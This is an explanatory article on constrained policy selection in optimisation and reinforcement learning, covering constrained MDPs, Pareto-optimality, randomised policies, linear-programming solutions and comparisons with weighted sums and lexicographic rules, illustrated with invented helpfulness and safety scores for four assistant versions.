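# Optimising one objective subject to minimum levels on others: constrained policy selection and its guarantees

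## What it means to set a minimum level and optimise the rest

Constrained policy selection is a way of choosing how a system should behave when its designer cares about more than one thing. The designer picks one quantity to maximise and sets a minimum level for each of the others. The designer then rules out any option that misses a minimum, however well it does elsewhere, and chooses the remaining option that does best on the quantity being maximised. Engineers apply this method from mathematical optimisation to communication networks, robots and, more recently, language models.

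The economist George Stigler posed a well-known problem of this form in the 1940s. He asked which combination of 77 foods would supply at least the recommended daily amount of each of nine nutrients at the lowest cost. The answer was wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, at about 11 cents a day in 1939 dollars. Stigler did not recommend this diet to anyone. Taste and variety did not affect the solution because they had no minimum level and were not part of the cost. In every problem of this type, whatever the designer leaves out of both the objective and the minimum levels has no influence on the result.

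### The problem in symbols

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing what a system does in each situation. It may be random, assigning a probability to each possible action. A trained language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of any text it receives.

An objective is a number that measures how well a policy does in one respect, usually on average over the situations it will meet. The primary objective, J0(π), is the one to maximise. The secondary objectives, J1(π), J2(π) and so on, each have a minimum level, or threshold: d1, d2 and so on. The problem is then to

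maximise J0(π) over all policies π, subject to Ji(π) ≥ di for every secondary objective i.

A policy is feasible if it meets every minimum level, and the problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post on the theory, describes an easy check for problems with a single secondary objective, which is to ignore the primary objective, find the highest value of J1 that any policy can reach, and see whether it is at least d1. With several secondary objectives, repeating this check for each one is not enough, because there may be no policy that meets all the minimums at once, even if each can be met separately.

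For a system that acts step by step, such as a robot, each objective is a total over time. At every step t the system is in some state s_t, takes an action a_t, and collects several rewards at once, one for each objective. The post defines the value of a policy on objective i as

Ji(π) = E[ r_i(s_0, a_0) + γ r_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2, a_2) + … ].

Here r_i is the reward for objective i, and E is the average over the randomness in the policy and in the world. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value. This kind of model, with one reward to maximise and limits on the expected totals of the others, is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The definition is simpler for an assistant that answers one question at a time. Each answer gets a score on each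 measure, and J_i is the average score on measure i.

A higher J0 is always better, but a higher J1 matters only up to its minimum level, d1. A policy cannot make up for a shortfall on J1 with a high J0, as it could if the designer added the objectives together with fixed weights.

Much of the literature sets a maximum on a cost instead of a minimum on a benefit, but the two forms are equivalent. A cost constraint C(π) ≤ c holds exactly when −C(π) ≥ −c, so the designer can set J1 = −C and d1 = −c. Minimising a cost, as in the diet problem, is likewise the same as maximising its negative. One quantity can also have both a minimum and a maximum. If both are d, the constraints J1 ≥ d and −J1 ≥ −d leave only the policies for which J1 is exactly d.

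### Four candidate assistants

Suppose that a developer has four versions of an assistant and has to release one of them. Evaluators have scored each version for helpfulness, H, in points, and for safety, S, the percentage of its answers that they judge safe. The developer requires S ≥ 90. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Policy | Helpfulness H (points) | Safety S (% of answers judged safe) | Meets S ≥ 90? |
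|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | No |
| B | 70 | 95 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 99 | Yes |
| D | 72 | 90 | Yes |

In the notation above, J0 is H, J1 is S and d1 is 90. Policy A is the most helpful by a wide margin, but it falls 10 percentage points short of the minimum, which rules it out. This shortfall is its violation. Among the feasible candidates, B scores 70 on helpfulness, C scores 40 and D scores 72, so D is the best single candidate. If the developer had written the requirement as a ceiling, with at most 10% of answers judged unsafe, A would still have been ruled out and D chosen.

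Many people would prefer B to D, since B scores 5 percentage points higher on safety and 2 points lower on helpfulness. That preference is reasonable, but a requirement of S ≥ 90 does not express it. A developer with that preference either wants a higher minimum (at 91, D drops out and B becomes the best) or values extra safety above the minimum, in which case a threshold alone does not describe what she wants.

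The result also depends on which objective the developer optimises. If she maximises safety and requires H ≥ 70, she selects B. If she optimises a third quantity, such as the cost of running the assistant, and requires both H ≥ 85 and S ≥ 90, no candidate qualifies, because the only one that meets the helpfulness requirement is A, which is also the only one that fails on safety.

### Pareto-optimality

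A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Switching to another available policy can therefore improve one objective only by worsening another.

All four candidates pass this test. From most to least helpful, they are A, D, B and C, with safety scores of 80, 90, 95 and 99. Switching from one to another therefore improves one measure and worsens the other. Pareto-optimality alone doesn't help the developer choose, because only the minimum level eliminates any candidates.

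Whether a version is Pareto-optimal depends on which other versions are available. A fifth version that scored 75 on helpfulness and 92 on safety would beat D on both, so D would no longer be Pareto-optimal, though B still would be.

Maximising one objective under minimum levels on the others always produces a Pareto-optimal policy if the solution is unique. If another policy were at least as good as the solution on every objective and better on one, it would also meet every minimum and score at least as high on J0. It would then be a second solution, which contradicts uniqueness. If several solutions tie, some may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, suppose we add a version E with H = 72 and S = 85 to the original four and lower the requirement to S ≥ 85. D and E now tie for the highest helpfulness among the feasible candidates, and a procedure that compares only H may return E, although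 D is just as helpful and safer. Breaking ties in favour of the secondary objective prevents this.

### Where the method comes from

Recent work on language models often traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions. In a 1956 paper, Simon coined the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys how the idea developed and finds its two elements in an article Simon published in 1955. The first is the aspiration level, the minimum that a person will accept. Simon thought it more realistic to set a level for each attribute than a single level for overall value. Somebody looking for a house, for example, can set separate levels for price, floor size and location, and never has to convert square metres into money. The second element is search, in which the person examines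 options in turn, takes one that meets the levels, and may lower the levels if nothing does.

Simon's satisficer accepts the first option that meets its aspiration levels instead of searching for the best one. If those levels are 60 for helpfulness and 90 for safety, and it considers the four assistants in alphabetical order, it rejects A on safety, accepts B and stops without examining D. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies minimum levels to language models, cites Simon for the strategy of "optimizing primary objectives while ensuring others meet acceptable thresholds". On Artinger and colleagues' account, only the thresholds in that strategy come from Simon.

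The full combination has a clearer ancestor in the ε-constraint method, which Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer introduced in 1971 for problems with several objectives. It keeps one objective, turns the rest into constraints with bounds (the ε of the name), and solves the problem repeatedly with different bounds. GAMS's *The eps-Constraint Method*, which describes a ready-made version for the GAMS optimisation software, presents it as a way to generate Pareto-optimal solutions "under certain conditions"; ties like the one between D and E show why conditions are needed. Applied to the original four assistants, the method recovers the whole table. Any safety requirement up to 80 yields A, one above 80 and up to 90 yields D, one above 90 and up to 95 yields B, and one above 95 and up to 99 yields C. Beyond 99 the problem is infeasible. The method was meant to show the trade-offs to a decision-maker,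 who would then choose among them. A designer who sets one minimum level in advance solves just one problem in that series, and may never learn how much a slightly different level would have changed the result on the objective being optimised.

The standard reference for decisions that unfold over time is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It covers a single controller that has several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. Earlier, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) studied how to maximise a long-run average reward under any number of cost ceilings, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) did the same for discounted rewards, as defined above.

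Many current problems have this form. In robot control, a designer may want a robot to run as cheaply as possible while still completing its task at a required rate. In medical dosing, the aim can be to find the dose with the largest expected benefit among those whose risk of serious side effects stays below a limit. In language-model training, developers maximise a score for helpfulness while limiting a score for harm, as in Safe RLHF. A developer can also impose the minimum on a finished model without retraining it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It adjusts the probabilities of the next token to maximise the expected primary score, less a penalty for straying from the original model, while keeping the expected score on each other measure at or above its threshold.

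### What a guarantee could mean

Suppose the developer now guarantees that the assistant meets S ≥ 90. A user would need answers to four questions before relying on that guarantee.

- When does the minimum hold?
- For which cases does it hold?
- With what confidence does anyone know that it holds?
- On whose measurement does it hold?

Timing matters because an algorithm may approach the constraint gradually. A finished policy with S = 90 can follow many intermediate versions with S = 80, below the minimum. Those violations may be harmless unless the intermediate versions answered real users or moved a real robot arm, in which case the harm came before the guarantee took effect.

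S is an average over cases, so very different policies can have the same S. If 1,000 of 10,000 questions concern medicines, an assistant that answers all of those unsafely and the rest safely has S = 90. An assistant that gives unsafe answers to one question in ten on every subject also has S = 90. Both satisfy the constraint as written, but a patient asking about drug interactions would be far worse off with the first.

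The developer has to estimate S from a sample, and the estimate varies from sample to sample. If an assistant's true safety rate is 85%, a test on 100 randomly chosen questions will still show 90 or more safe answers about one time in ten. A statistical guarantee therefore includes a confidence parameter, δ, which is the largest probability the developer will accept that the procedure returns a policy that breaks the constraint.

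Enforcing a minimum level of safety requires some way to judge safety, and for language models the judge is often another model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports a small experiment that shows this dependence. The researchers took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety research, generated answers with the open model Zephyr-7B-β, and scored them for harmlessness with a reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgements. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The paper uses this result to justify a minimum level of around −12, which is reasonable as a rough calibration. But GPT-4 still judged up to a tenth of the answers above that level to be harmful, and a human panel might set a different threshold. The experiment also sorted individual answers by score, whereas the method constrains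 the expected score, so an average of −12 could include some answers far below it. Finally, the calibration comes from one model's answers, and it could shift once an algorithm starts choosing answers for their helpfulness among those that just clear the threshold.

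## The best policy under a constraint, and why it may have to randomise

Among the four assistants, version D was the most helpful one with S ≥ 90, but the developer can do better by randomising between A and B. If she sends each incoming question to A with probability one third and to B with probability two thirds, average safety is 80/3 + 2 × 95/3 = 90, which just meets the minimum, and average helpfulness is 90/3 + 2 × 70/3 ≈ 76.7, against 72 for D. If she instead sends each question to A with probability one fifth and to B otherwise, average safety is 92 and average helpfulness is 74, both higher than D's. So D is no longer Pareto-optimal once the developer can mix the four versions.

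If only helpfulness mattered, A alone would beat any mixture, because no average of 90 and 70 exceeds 90. The minimum level rules out using A alone, but a mixture can include A if another version makes up its shortfall. A misses the minimum by 10 percentage points and B clears it by 5, so two answers from B offset one from A.

### Writing the problem as a linear programme

A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state. A designer with four versions to choose from can try the mixtures by hand, but a system that acts step by step has too many deterministic policies for that. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are about a trillion. Theorists avoid this search by solving for different unknowns.

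Besides its rewards and discount factor, a constrained Markov decision process has a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a start distribution μ, which gives the probability of starting in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019) take an example from Altman's book, a queue with one server and limited room for customers. The state is the number of customers in the queue. At each step the controller chooses how likely the server is to finish a job and how likely a new customer is to join. Faster service costs more, and so does admitting fewer customers. The controller has to keep delay low while keeping each of these two costs within its own limit.

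The new unknowns are the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a policy π, the occupancy measure is

x_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ P(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ P(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² P(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + … ].

Each probability inside the brackets is the chance that the system is in state s and takes action a at that particular step. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all state-action pairs add up to 1, so x_π(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the system spends on the pair. Multiplying each share by the reward it earns, and adding up over all pairs, gives the expected total:

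(1 − γ) Ji(π) = Σ x_π(s, a) r_i(s, a).

The right-hand side is linear in the occupancies and depends on the policy only through them. The assistant example has one state and four actions, so the occupancies are the shares of questions that go to A, B, C and D, and the formula reduces to the averages worked out above.

The constrained problem is now a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear conditions:

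maximise Σ x(s, a) r_0(s, a), subject to

- Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,
- Σ x(s, a) r_i(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) di for every secondary objective i,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The equation for each state is a balance of flows. Time spent in s has to come either from starting there or from moving there from somewhere else. Every set of numbers that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, and the designer can read that policy off the solution. In state s it takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. (In a state with zero occupancy, any action will do.)

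Standard methods solve linear programmes efficiently. They also determine whether any policy meets several minimum levels at once, provided all the objectives share one discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that checking feasibility can become intractable when the constraints have different discount factors.

### An example with two states

Csaba Szepesvári, who wrote that post, gives a small example in which randomising is essential. The system starts on the left or the right. On the right it can only stay, which earns +1 on both objectives. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns +1 on the primary objective and −1 on the secondary one. The minimum level for the secondary objective is 0. He sets γ = 0, so only the first step counts.

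Let the system start on the left with probability 0.8, and let p be the probability that it stays there. The two objectives are then

J0 = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p and J1 = −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 0.8p − 0.6.

The constraint J1 ≥ 0 requires p ≥ 0.75. Since J0 falls as p rises, the best choice is exactly 0.75.

| Probability of staying on the left | J0 | J1 | Meets J1 ≥ 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 | No |
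| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |

Only the rows for 0 and 1 are deterministic policies, and of those only "always stay" is feasible. It earns 0.2, half as much as the randomised policy. The linear programme also gives the randomised policy. Its solution has an occupancy of 0.6 for staying on the left, 0.2 for moving and 0.2 for staying on the right, so the probability of staying when on the left is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

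The best policy also depends on where the system is likely to start. When the probability β of starting on the left is above 0.5, the best p is (2β − 1)/β. At β = 0.6 the system should stay on the left one time in three, and at β = 0.9 eight times in nine. The start probabilities matter even once the system is on the left, because every start on the right earns a surplus on the secondary objective, and that surplus lets the system move from the left more often while still meeting the required minimum. An ordinary decision process, with one reward and no constraints, always has a deterministic policy that is best for every start distribution.

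A policy tuned on one mix of starting situations can therefore break the constraint when deployed on another. For example, with p = 0.75 and β = 0.9, J1 is 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 = −0.125.

### How much randomness the best policy needs

The linear programme can ignore the history of past states and actions without missing a better policy, because some stationary policy is always among the best. A stationary policy chooses actions using only the current state and follows the same rule at every step. Given any policy with occupancies x(s, a), we can build a stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. The balance equations for this stationary policy have exactly one solution, because γ is less than 1, and the original policy's occupancies satisfy them. The two policies therefore have the same occupancies and the same expected total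 on every objective.

With n minimum levels, the best policy needs to randomise in at most n states. Szepesvári cites the third chapter of Altman's book for this result, which follows from counting the constraints in the linear programme. There is one equation for each state and one inequality for each minimum level. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of equations and inequalities. With |S| states, that makes at most |S| + n non-zero occupancies. Each visited state needs at least one, for the action taken there, which leaves at most n extra actions across all states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same limit on extra actions for models with infinitely many states.

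A similar bound holds for mixtures of whole policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, show that with J constraints on undiscounted totals, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal. A developer with hundreds of candidate assistants and one safety minimum would never need to mix more than two. Redundant constraints do not raise the number. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages, r + 1 deterministic policies are enough if the constraints that hold with equality at the optimum span r dimensions. If the developer wrote her safety requirement twice, as "at least 90% safe" and "at most 10% unsafe", she would have two constraints but r = 1.

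A stationary policy that randomises in just one state may still have to choose an action at random every time the system returns to that state, which can happen infinitely often. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* also describes optimal policies that randomise only up to some step and then follow a fixed deterministic rule.

### The case against drawing lots

Szepesvári concedes that in many applications randomisation is "too hard to sell". If chance decides what each visitor to a website sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result, and how anyone could explain or reproduce it. A computer can repeat the same pseudorandom draws, which helps to reproduce the result but not to explain it or decide who is accountable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes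 lanes at random.

The objection is stronger for the assistants. Evaluators judged 20% of A's answers unsafe and 5% of B's. Under the mixture, the developer sends a third of the questions to A even though she has tested it and knows it doesn't meet her requirement. Somebody who acts on an unsafe answer from A can point out that the developer had another version that gave unsafe answers a quarter as often. If the answer had come from D, she could at least say that she had released the most helpful version that met the requirement.

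The timing of the draw affects how unsafe answers are spread across users. If the developer draws afresh for each question, a user who asks 30 questions can expect three unsafe answers, the same number as from D. If she instead draws once for each user, users who draw A can expect six unsafe answers in 30, and users who draw B one or two. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues define a mixed policy in this second way in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, with a single draw before the first action that fixes the policy for the whole episode. S is 90 and H is 76.7 in both cases, so the constrained problem gives the developer no reason to choose the fairer option of drawing for each question.

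Randomising can be defended, at least when the draw is made separately for each question. If A answers one question in five, a user can expect answers that are, on average, both safer and more helpful than D's, so a developer who insists on D because it is deterministic leaves her users worse off.

The developer can also mix A and B without randomising. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate one way with a temperature regulator. Its cooler always produces temperatures below the target range and its heater always produces temperatures above it. The controller tracks the average temperature so far, switches on the cooler when that average rises above the range, and switches on the heater when it falls below. The average ends up in the range although the temperature itself never does. The developer could do the same by using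 A while the running safety average is comfortably above 90 and B otherwise. She could also sort questions between A and B by some irrelevant feature of their wording. In models where no single state has positive probability, a fixed rule of this kind can match any randomised policy, because it can divide similar states between actions as finely as needed. These methods make the choice reproducible, but a user whose question goes to A still gets the less safe of the two.

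### What it costs to forbid randomising

For the assistants, banning mixtures lowers helpfulness by 4.7 points. The proportional loss can be much larger in other problems. In the two-state example with β = 0.51, the best randomised policy scores 0.98 on the primary objective, just below the unconstrained maximum of 1. The only feasible deterministic policy scores 0.49, the lowest score any policy can get.

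The ban on randomising also makes the problem much harder to solve. Eugene Feinberg proved this in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) by linking it to the classic puzzle of deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The puzzle is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems that nobody yet knows how to solve efficiently.

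Szepesvári sketches a version of the argument in which even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. Each town is a state and each road out of it is an action. The system starts in one particular town and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves that town, with γ = 1/2. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given town, so it either returns to the start every m steps, for some fixed m, giving an expected total of 1/(1 − (1/2)^m), or never returns, giving a total of 1. With four towns, the total is 16/15 for a complete round trip, 8/7 for a three-step loop and 4/3 for a two-step loop. Suppose the constraints require a total of at least 16/15 and at most 16/15. A deterministic policy can meet both only by returning every four steps. It cannot pass through any other town twice on the way, because it would then repeat that loop for ever and never return to the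 start, so it must visit every town once. Anyone who could quickly tell whether a feasible deterministic policy exists could therefore tell just as quickly whether there is a round trip that visits every town once.

Randomised policies avoid this difficulty. For example, a policy also earns exactly 16/15 if, each time it leaves the start, it makes a two-step loop with probability one quarter and otherwise never returns. It meets both conditions without making a complete round trip, and the linear programme can find such policies efficiently.

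The argument relies on two constraints, a minimum and a maximum on the same total. With only a minimum, feasibility is easy to check, because some deterministic policy always reaches the highest possible value on a single objective, but finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still NP-hard. But McMahan shows that, for one constraint on an expected total, an algorithm can get as close to optimal as the designer likes in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows only as a power of the problem's size and the accuracy required.

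McMahan's method swaps the objective and the constraint. It fixes a target for the primary reward and looks for the lowest-cost way to reach it. In each state, the target is the reward still to be earned from there. When the system chooses an action, it also sets a target for each possible next state. The immediate reward plus the probability-weighted average of those targets must at least equal the current target. Working backwards from the last step gives the lowest cost for every state and target. The number of possible targets would grow too large, so the algorithm rounds them. The rounding affects only the reward, so the policy may earn slightly less but stays within its cost limit. The method does not extend to several such constraints at once, and McMahan cites proofs that no efficient approximation is possible in that case.

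### Whether one reward can express any goal

Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error to collect reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. A goal that includes a minimum level on a second objective is an obvious test of this hypothesis.

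The two-state example is a problem for the hypothesis because no single reward on the same states and actions picks out the policy that the designer wants. With γ = 0, the expected reward changes linearly with p. If p = 0.75 maximises it, the line must be flat, so every other value of p maximises it too, including p = 0, which breaks the constraint. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting unless the problem has no minimum levels. He still recommends work on single-reward methods, partly because algorithms for constrained problems can use them as components while adjusting the weight on each constraint.

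In defence of the hypothesis, David Silver and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that general methods built on it are preferable to specialised methods for multiple objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes this position. Weighted combinations do not help in the two-state example, because each is itself a single reward.

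*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can express any deterministic memoryless policy if it is +1 when the system takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This is correct, but the designer must already know the policy she wants, and it does not cover policies that have to randomise. A better defence of using a single reward is to allow a richer description of the state. McMahan's method does this for deterministic policies by including in each state the reward still to be earned, so that an ordinary decision process with a single cost function is enough.

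*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the most exact account of when a single reward can represent a goal. They treat a goal as preferences between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a single reward can represent it if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Two matter here. Independence requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with some third option. Continuity requires that if you rank three options, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to you as the middle one.

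The developer's goal violates both independence and continuity. She prefers B to A because A is infeasible. Mixing B with itself leaves it unchanged, so independence implies that she also prefers B to any mixture of A and B. But she ranks the mixture with one third A above B, at 76.7 to B's 70. She also prefers that mixture to D, and D to A, so continuity requires some combination of the mixture and A to be exactly as good as D. No such combination exists, because the mixture has a safety score of exactly 90 and adding any more of A makes it infeasible, and therefore worse than D.

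The conclusion to draw depends on whether rationality requires independence. Someone who thinks it does can say that the developer has described her goal badly. If unsafe answers are bad, each one does some harm, and she should assign that harm a numerical penalty instead of caring so much about the difference between 89.9% and 90%. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues instead that a single reward excludes goals whose parts have no common measure or cannot be ranked against each other at all, and it recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goal. A developer has a goal of that kind if she has no fixed rate at which she would trade helpfulness for safety, or if her regulator has written 90% into a rule.

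## How minimum levels differ from weighted sums and other ways of combining objectives

A weighted sum sets a fixed rate of exchange between objectives. If a developer maximises H + wS, the weight w is the number of points of helpfulness she will give up for one more percentage point of safety. If she has no such rate, she needs a rule that requires different information. A minimum level requires the lowest value of S she will accept. Other rules require an order of importance or scores she can compare directly, and some require nothing until she has seen the available options.

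Her choice of rule determines which of the four assistants she releases. The table assumes that she has to release one version and cannot mix versions.

| Rule | Selected | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise H + wS, with w below 4/3 | A | 90 | 80 |
| Maximise H + wS, with w between 4/3 and 7.5 | B | 70 | 95 |
| Maximise H + wS, with w above 7.5 | C | 40 | 99 |
| Maximin: make the lower of the two scores as high as possible | A | 90 | 80 |
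| Strict priority for safety | C | 40 | 99 |
| Priority for safety, counted only up to 90 | D | 72 | 90 |
| Maximise H subject to S ≥ 90 | D | 72 | 90 |
| Pareto method | A, B, C and D | – | – |

All four versions are Pareto-optimal, so a Pareto method returns them all and leaves the choice for later.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

A is 20 points more helpful than B but 15 percentage points less safe, so they tie when 15w = 20, or w = 4/3. B and C tie at w = 7.5, where 4 percentage points of safety make up for 30 points of helpfulness. D never comes first, because it beats A only if w is above 1.8 and B only if w is below 0.4.

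On a chart of helpfulness against safety, D lies below the straight line from A to B, which passes through H = 76.7 at S = 90. A weighted sum can never select a point below a line between two other candidates. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), states the general result that linear weights reach only the convex parts of the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes.

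The developer could still get D from a single score if she penalised only the shortfall in safety. Suppose she subtracts k points from H for every percentage point by which S falls below 90. B, C and D lose nothing, A loses 10k points, and D scores highest whenever k is above 1.8. But this score depends on the policy's average safety, while reinforcement learning uses rewards for individual steps. One unsafe answer does not show that the average is below 90, so no reward for single answers adds up to this score. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give this as one reason for keeping objectives separate. Many learning algorithms rely on rewards that add up over time, and a non-linear preference over totals breaks that property.

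### Maximin and strict priority

Maximin selects the policy whose worst score is highest. The lower of the two scores is 80 for A, 70 for B, 40 for C and 72 for D, so maximin selects A, although A fails the safety requirement. The result also depends on the units, so maximin makes sense only when a point on one scale matters as much as a point on another. If the evaluators had counted helpfulness in half-points, every H would double, the lower scores would be 80, 95, 80 and 90, and maximin would select B.

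Maximin becomes more useful when the developer first subtracts each minimum level from the score it applies to. Each objective is then a margin, with zero meaning that the minimum is exactly met. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an opponent picks whichever requirement that policy meets worst. The best policy in this game meets every minimum if its worst margin is at least zero, and if that margin is negative, no policy meets them all. With the requirements H ≥ 85 and S ≥ 90, A has the best worst margin of the four versions, at −10. The best mixture of A and B, with four sevenths A, improves this to about −3.6, so no mixture of the two satisfies both requirements. Maximin can therefore establish whether a constrained problem has a solution, but it selects the feasible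 policy with the largest worst margin, while the solution to the constrained problem is the feasible policy with the highest J0.

Strict priority, or lexicographic choice, ranks the objectives and uses a lower-ranked one only to break ties on those above it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it as keeping the policies that do best on the first objective, then keeping those among them that do best on the second, and so on. With safety ranked first, this rule picks C without considering helpfulness. It would still pick C if C were only a hundredth of a percentage point safer than B and 30 points less helpful.

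One of the methods Skalse and colleagues use to train with strict priority solves a series of constrained problems. It maximises the first objective, then maximises the second while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the value it reached. Strict priority is therefore equivalent to setting the first objective's minimum level at its best attainable value. Skalse and colleagues present this as an advantage for safety, because the designer does not need to know in advance how safe a system can be in its environment.

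Designers often loosen the rule by adding slack, an amount by which the first objective may fall below its best value. With a slack of 4, the developer keeps versions with S of at least 95 and selects B. With a slack of 9, she keeps those with at least 90 and selects D, as she would with the minimum level. But the cutoff set by slack depends on the best candidate, while a minimum level of 90 stays fixed. If somebody builds a version with S = 100, a slack of 9 raises the cutoff to 91 and rules out D, whether or not the new version is useful.

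Thresholded lexicographic choice combines a priority order with fixed levels. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives every objective except the last a threshold, beyond which the user no longer cares about improvement, and compares min(score, threshold). With safety capped at 90, A scores 80 and the other three score 90, so helpfulness breaks the tie in favour of D. The constrained problem's primary objective therefore comes last in the order, because it is the only one without a cap.

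When some policy meets every minimum, thresholded choice and the constrained problem select the same policy. When no policy does, the constrained problem has no solution, but thresholded choice still selects one. For example, if the required safety is 99.5, it selects C, the version that comes closest. If several minimums conflict, it gives priority to the objective the designer ranked first.

Some learning algorithms apply the rule in each state separately rather than to the policy as a whole. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which builds on a 1998 method by Gábor and co-authors. A Q-value is the total reward a system can expect after taking a given action in a given state. The algorithm caps these values at the threshold and compares actions one state at a time, considering only deterministic policies.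 In the two-state example of the previous section, where the minimum was 0, the capped values on the left are 0 for staying and −1 for moving. The system therefore always stays, and earns half as much on the primary objective as the best randomised policy. Because the threshold applies in each state separately, the system cannot use the surplus from starts on the right to offset a shortfall on the left.

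### When a weight and a minimum agree

With free mixing, D is no longer a contender, as the previous section showed, and the geometric obstacle also disappears. The attainable pairs of helpfulness and safety now form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Through any point on the upper edge of such a set, we can draw a line that has the entire set on or below it. The slope of that line gives a weight for which the point maximises the weighted sum, so every solution of the constrained problem maximises some weighted sum.

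The best mixture, one third A and two thirds B, maximises the weighted sum only when the weight on safety is 4/3. At that weight A scores 90 + 80 × 4/3 ≈ 196.7, B scores 70 + 95 × 4/3 ≈ 196.7, and every mixture of the two scores the same. A procedure that maximises the sum may therefore return any of them, with safety anywhere from 80 to 95. A slightly lower weight gives A and a slightly higher one gives B, so no weight singles out the mixture the developer wants.

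This does not depend on the particular numbers. As the previous section noted, an unconstrained problem always has an optimal deterministic policy. So if the constrained solution has to randomise and also maximises a weighted sum, some deterministic policy must achieve the same weighted sum. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument and gives an example in which every policy ties.

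A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The best policy chooses between the two permitted moves with equal probability at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places. A weighted sum would replace the requirements with a reward of 1 for each step at the base, w1 for each step at the first site and w2 for each step at the second.

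- If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can. This takes up half its time, and the other half is too little for two sites that need a third each.
- If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays at that site for good.
- If both weights equal 1, every step pays the same wherever the robot is, so every possible policy is optimal.

The right weights exist, but they give no information about what the robot should do. For the assistants, a weight of 4/3 does rule out C and D. In both cases, the requirement itself is still needed to determine the choice.

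### When circumstances change

Suppose the developer chooses w = 2. B then scores 260, against 252 for D, 250 for A and 238 for C, so she releases B and is satisfied with its safety of 95. Later an update raises A's helpfulness from 90 to 110 and leaves its safety at 80. A now scores 270 and replaces B, so safety falls by 15 percentage points although nobody decided to lower it. Under S ≥ 90, A stays excluded and the developer keeps D. If she mixes A and B, the best mixture is still one third A, so helpfulness rises from 76.7 to 83.3 and safety stays at 90.

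Someone who would really trade two points of helpfulness for one percentage point of safety should welcome the switch, because A now offers 40 more points of helpfulness than B, and at her rate the lost safety is worth only 30. The switch is a mistake only if 2 was never her actual rate, but just a weight that happened to produce B. People often choose weights this way in practice, by trying one, looking at the behaviour and adjusting.

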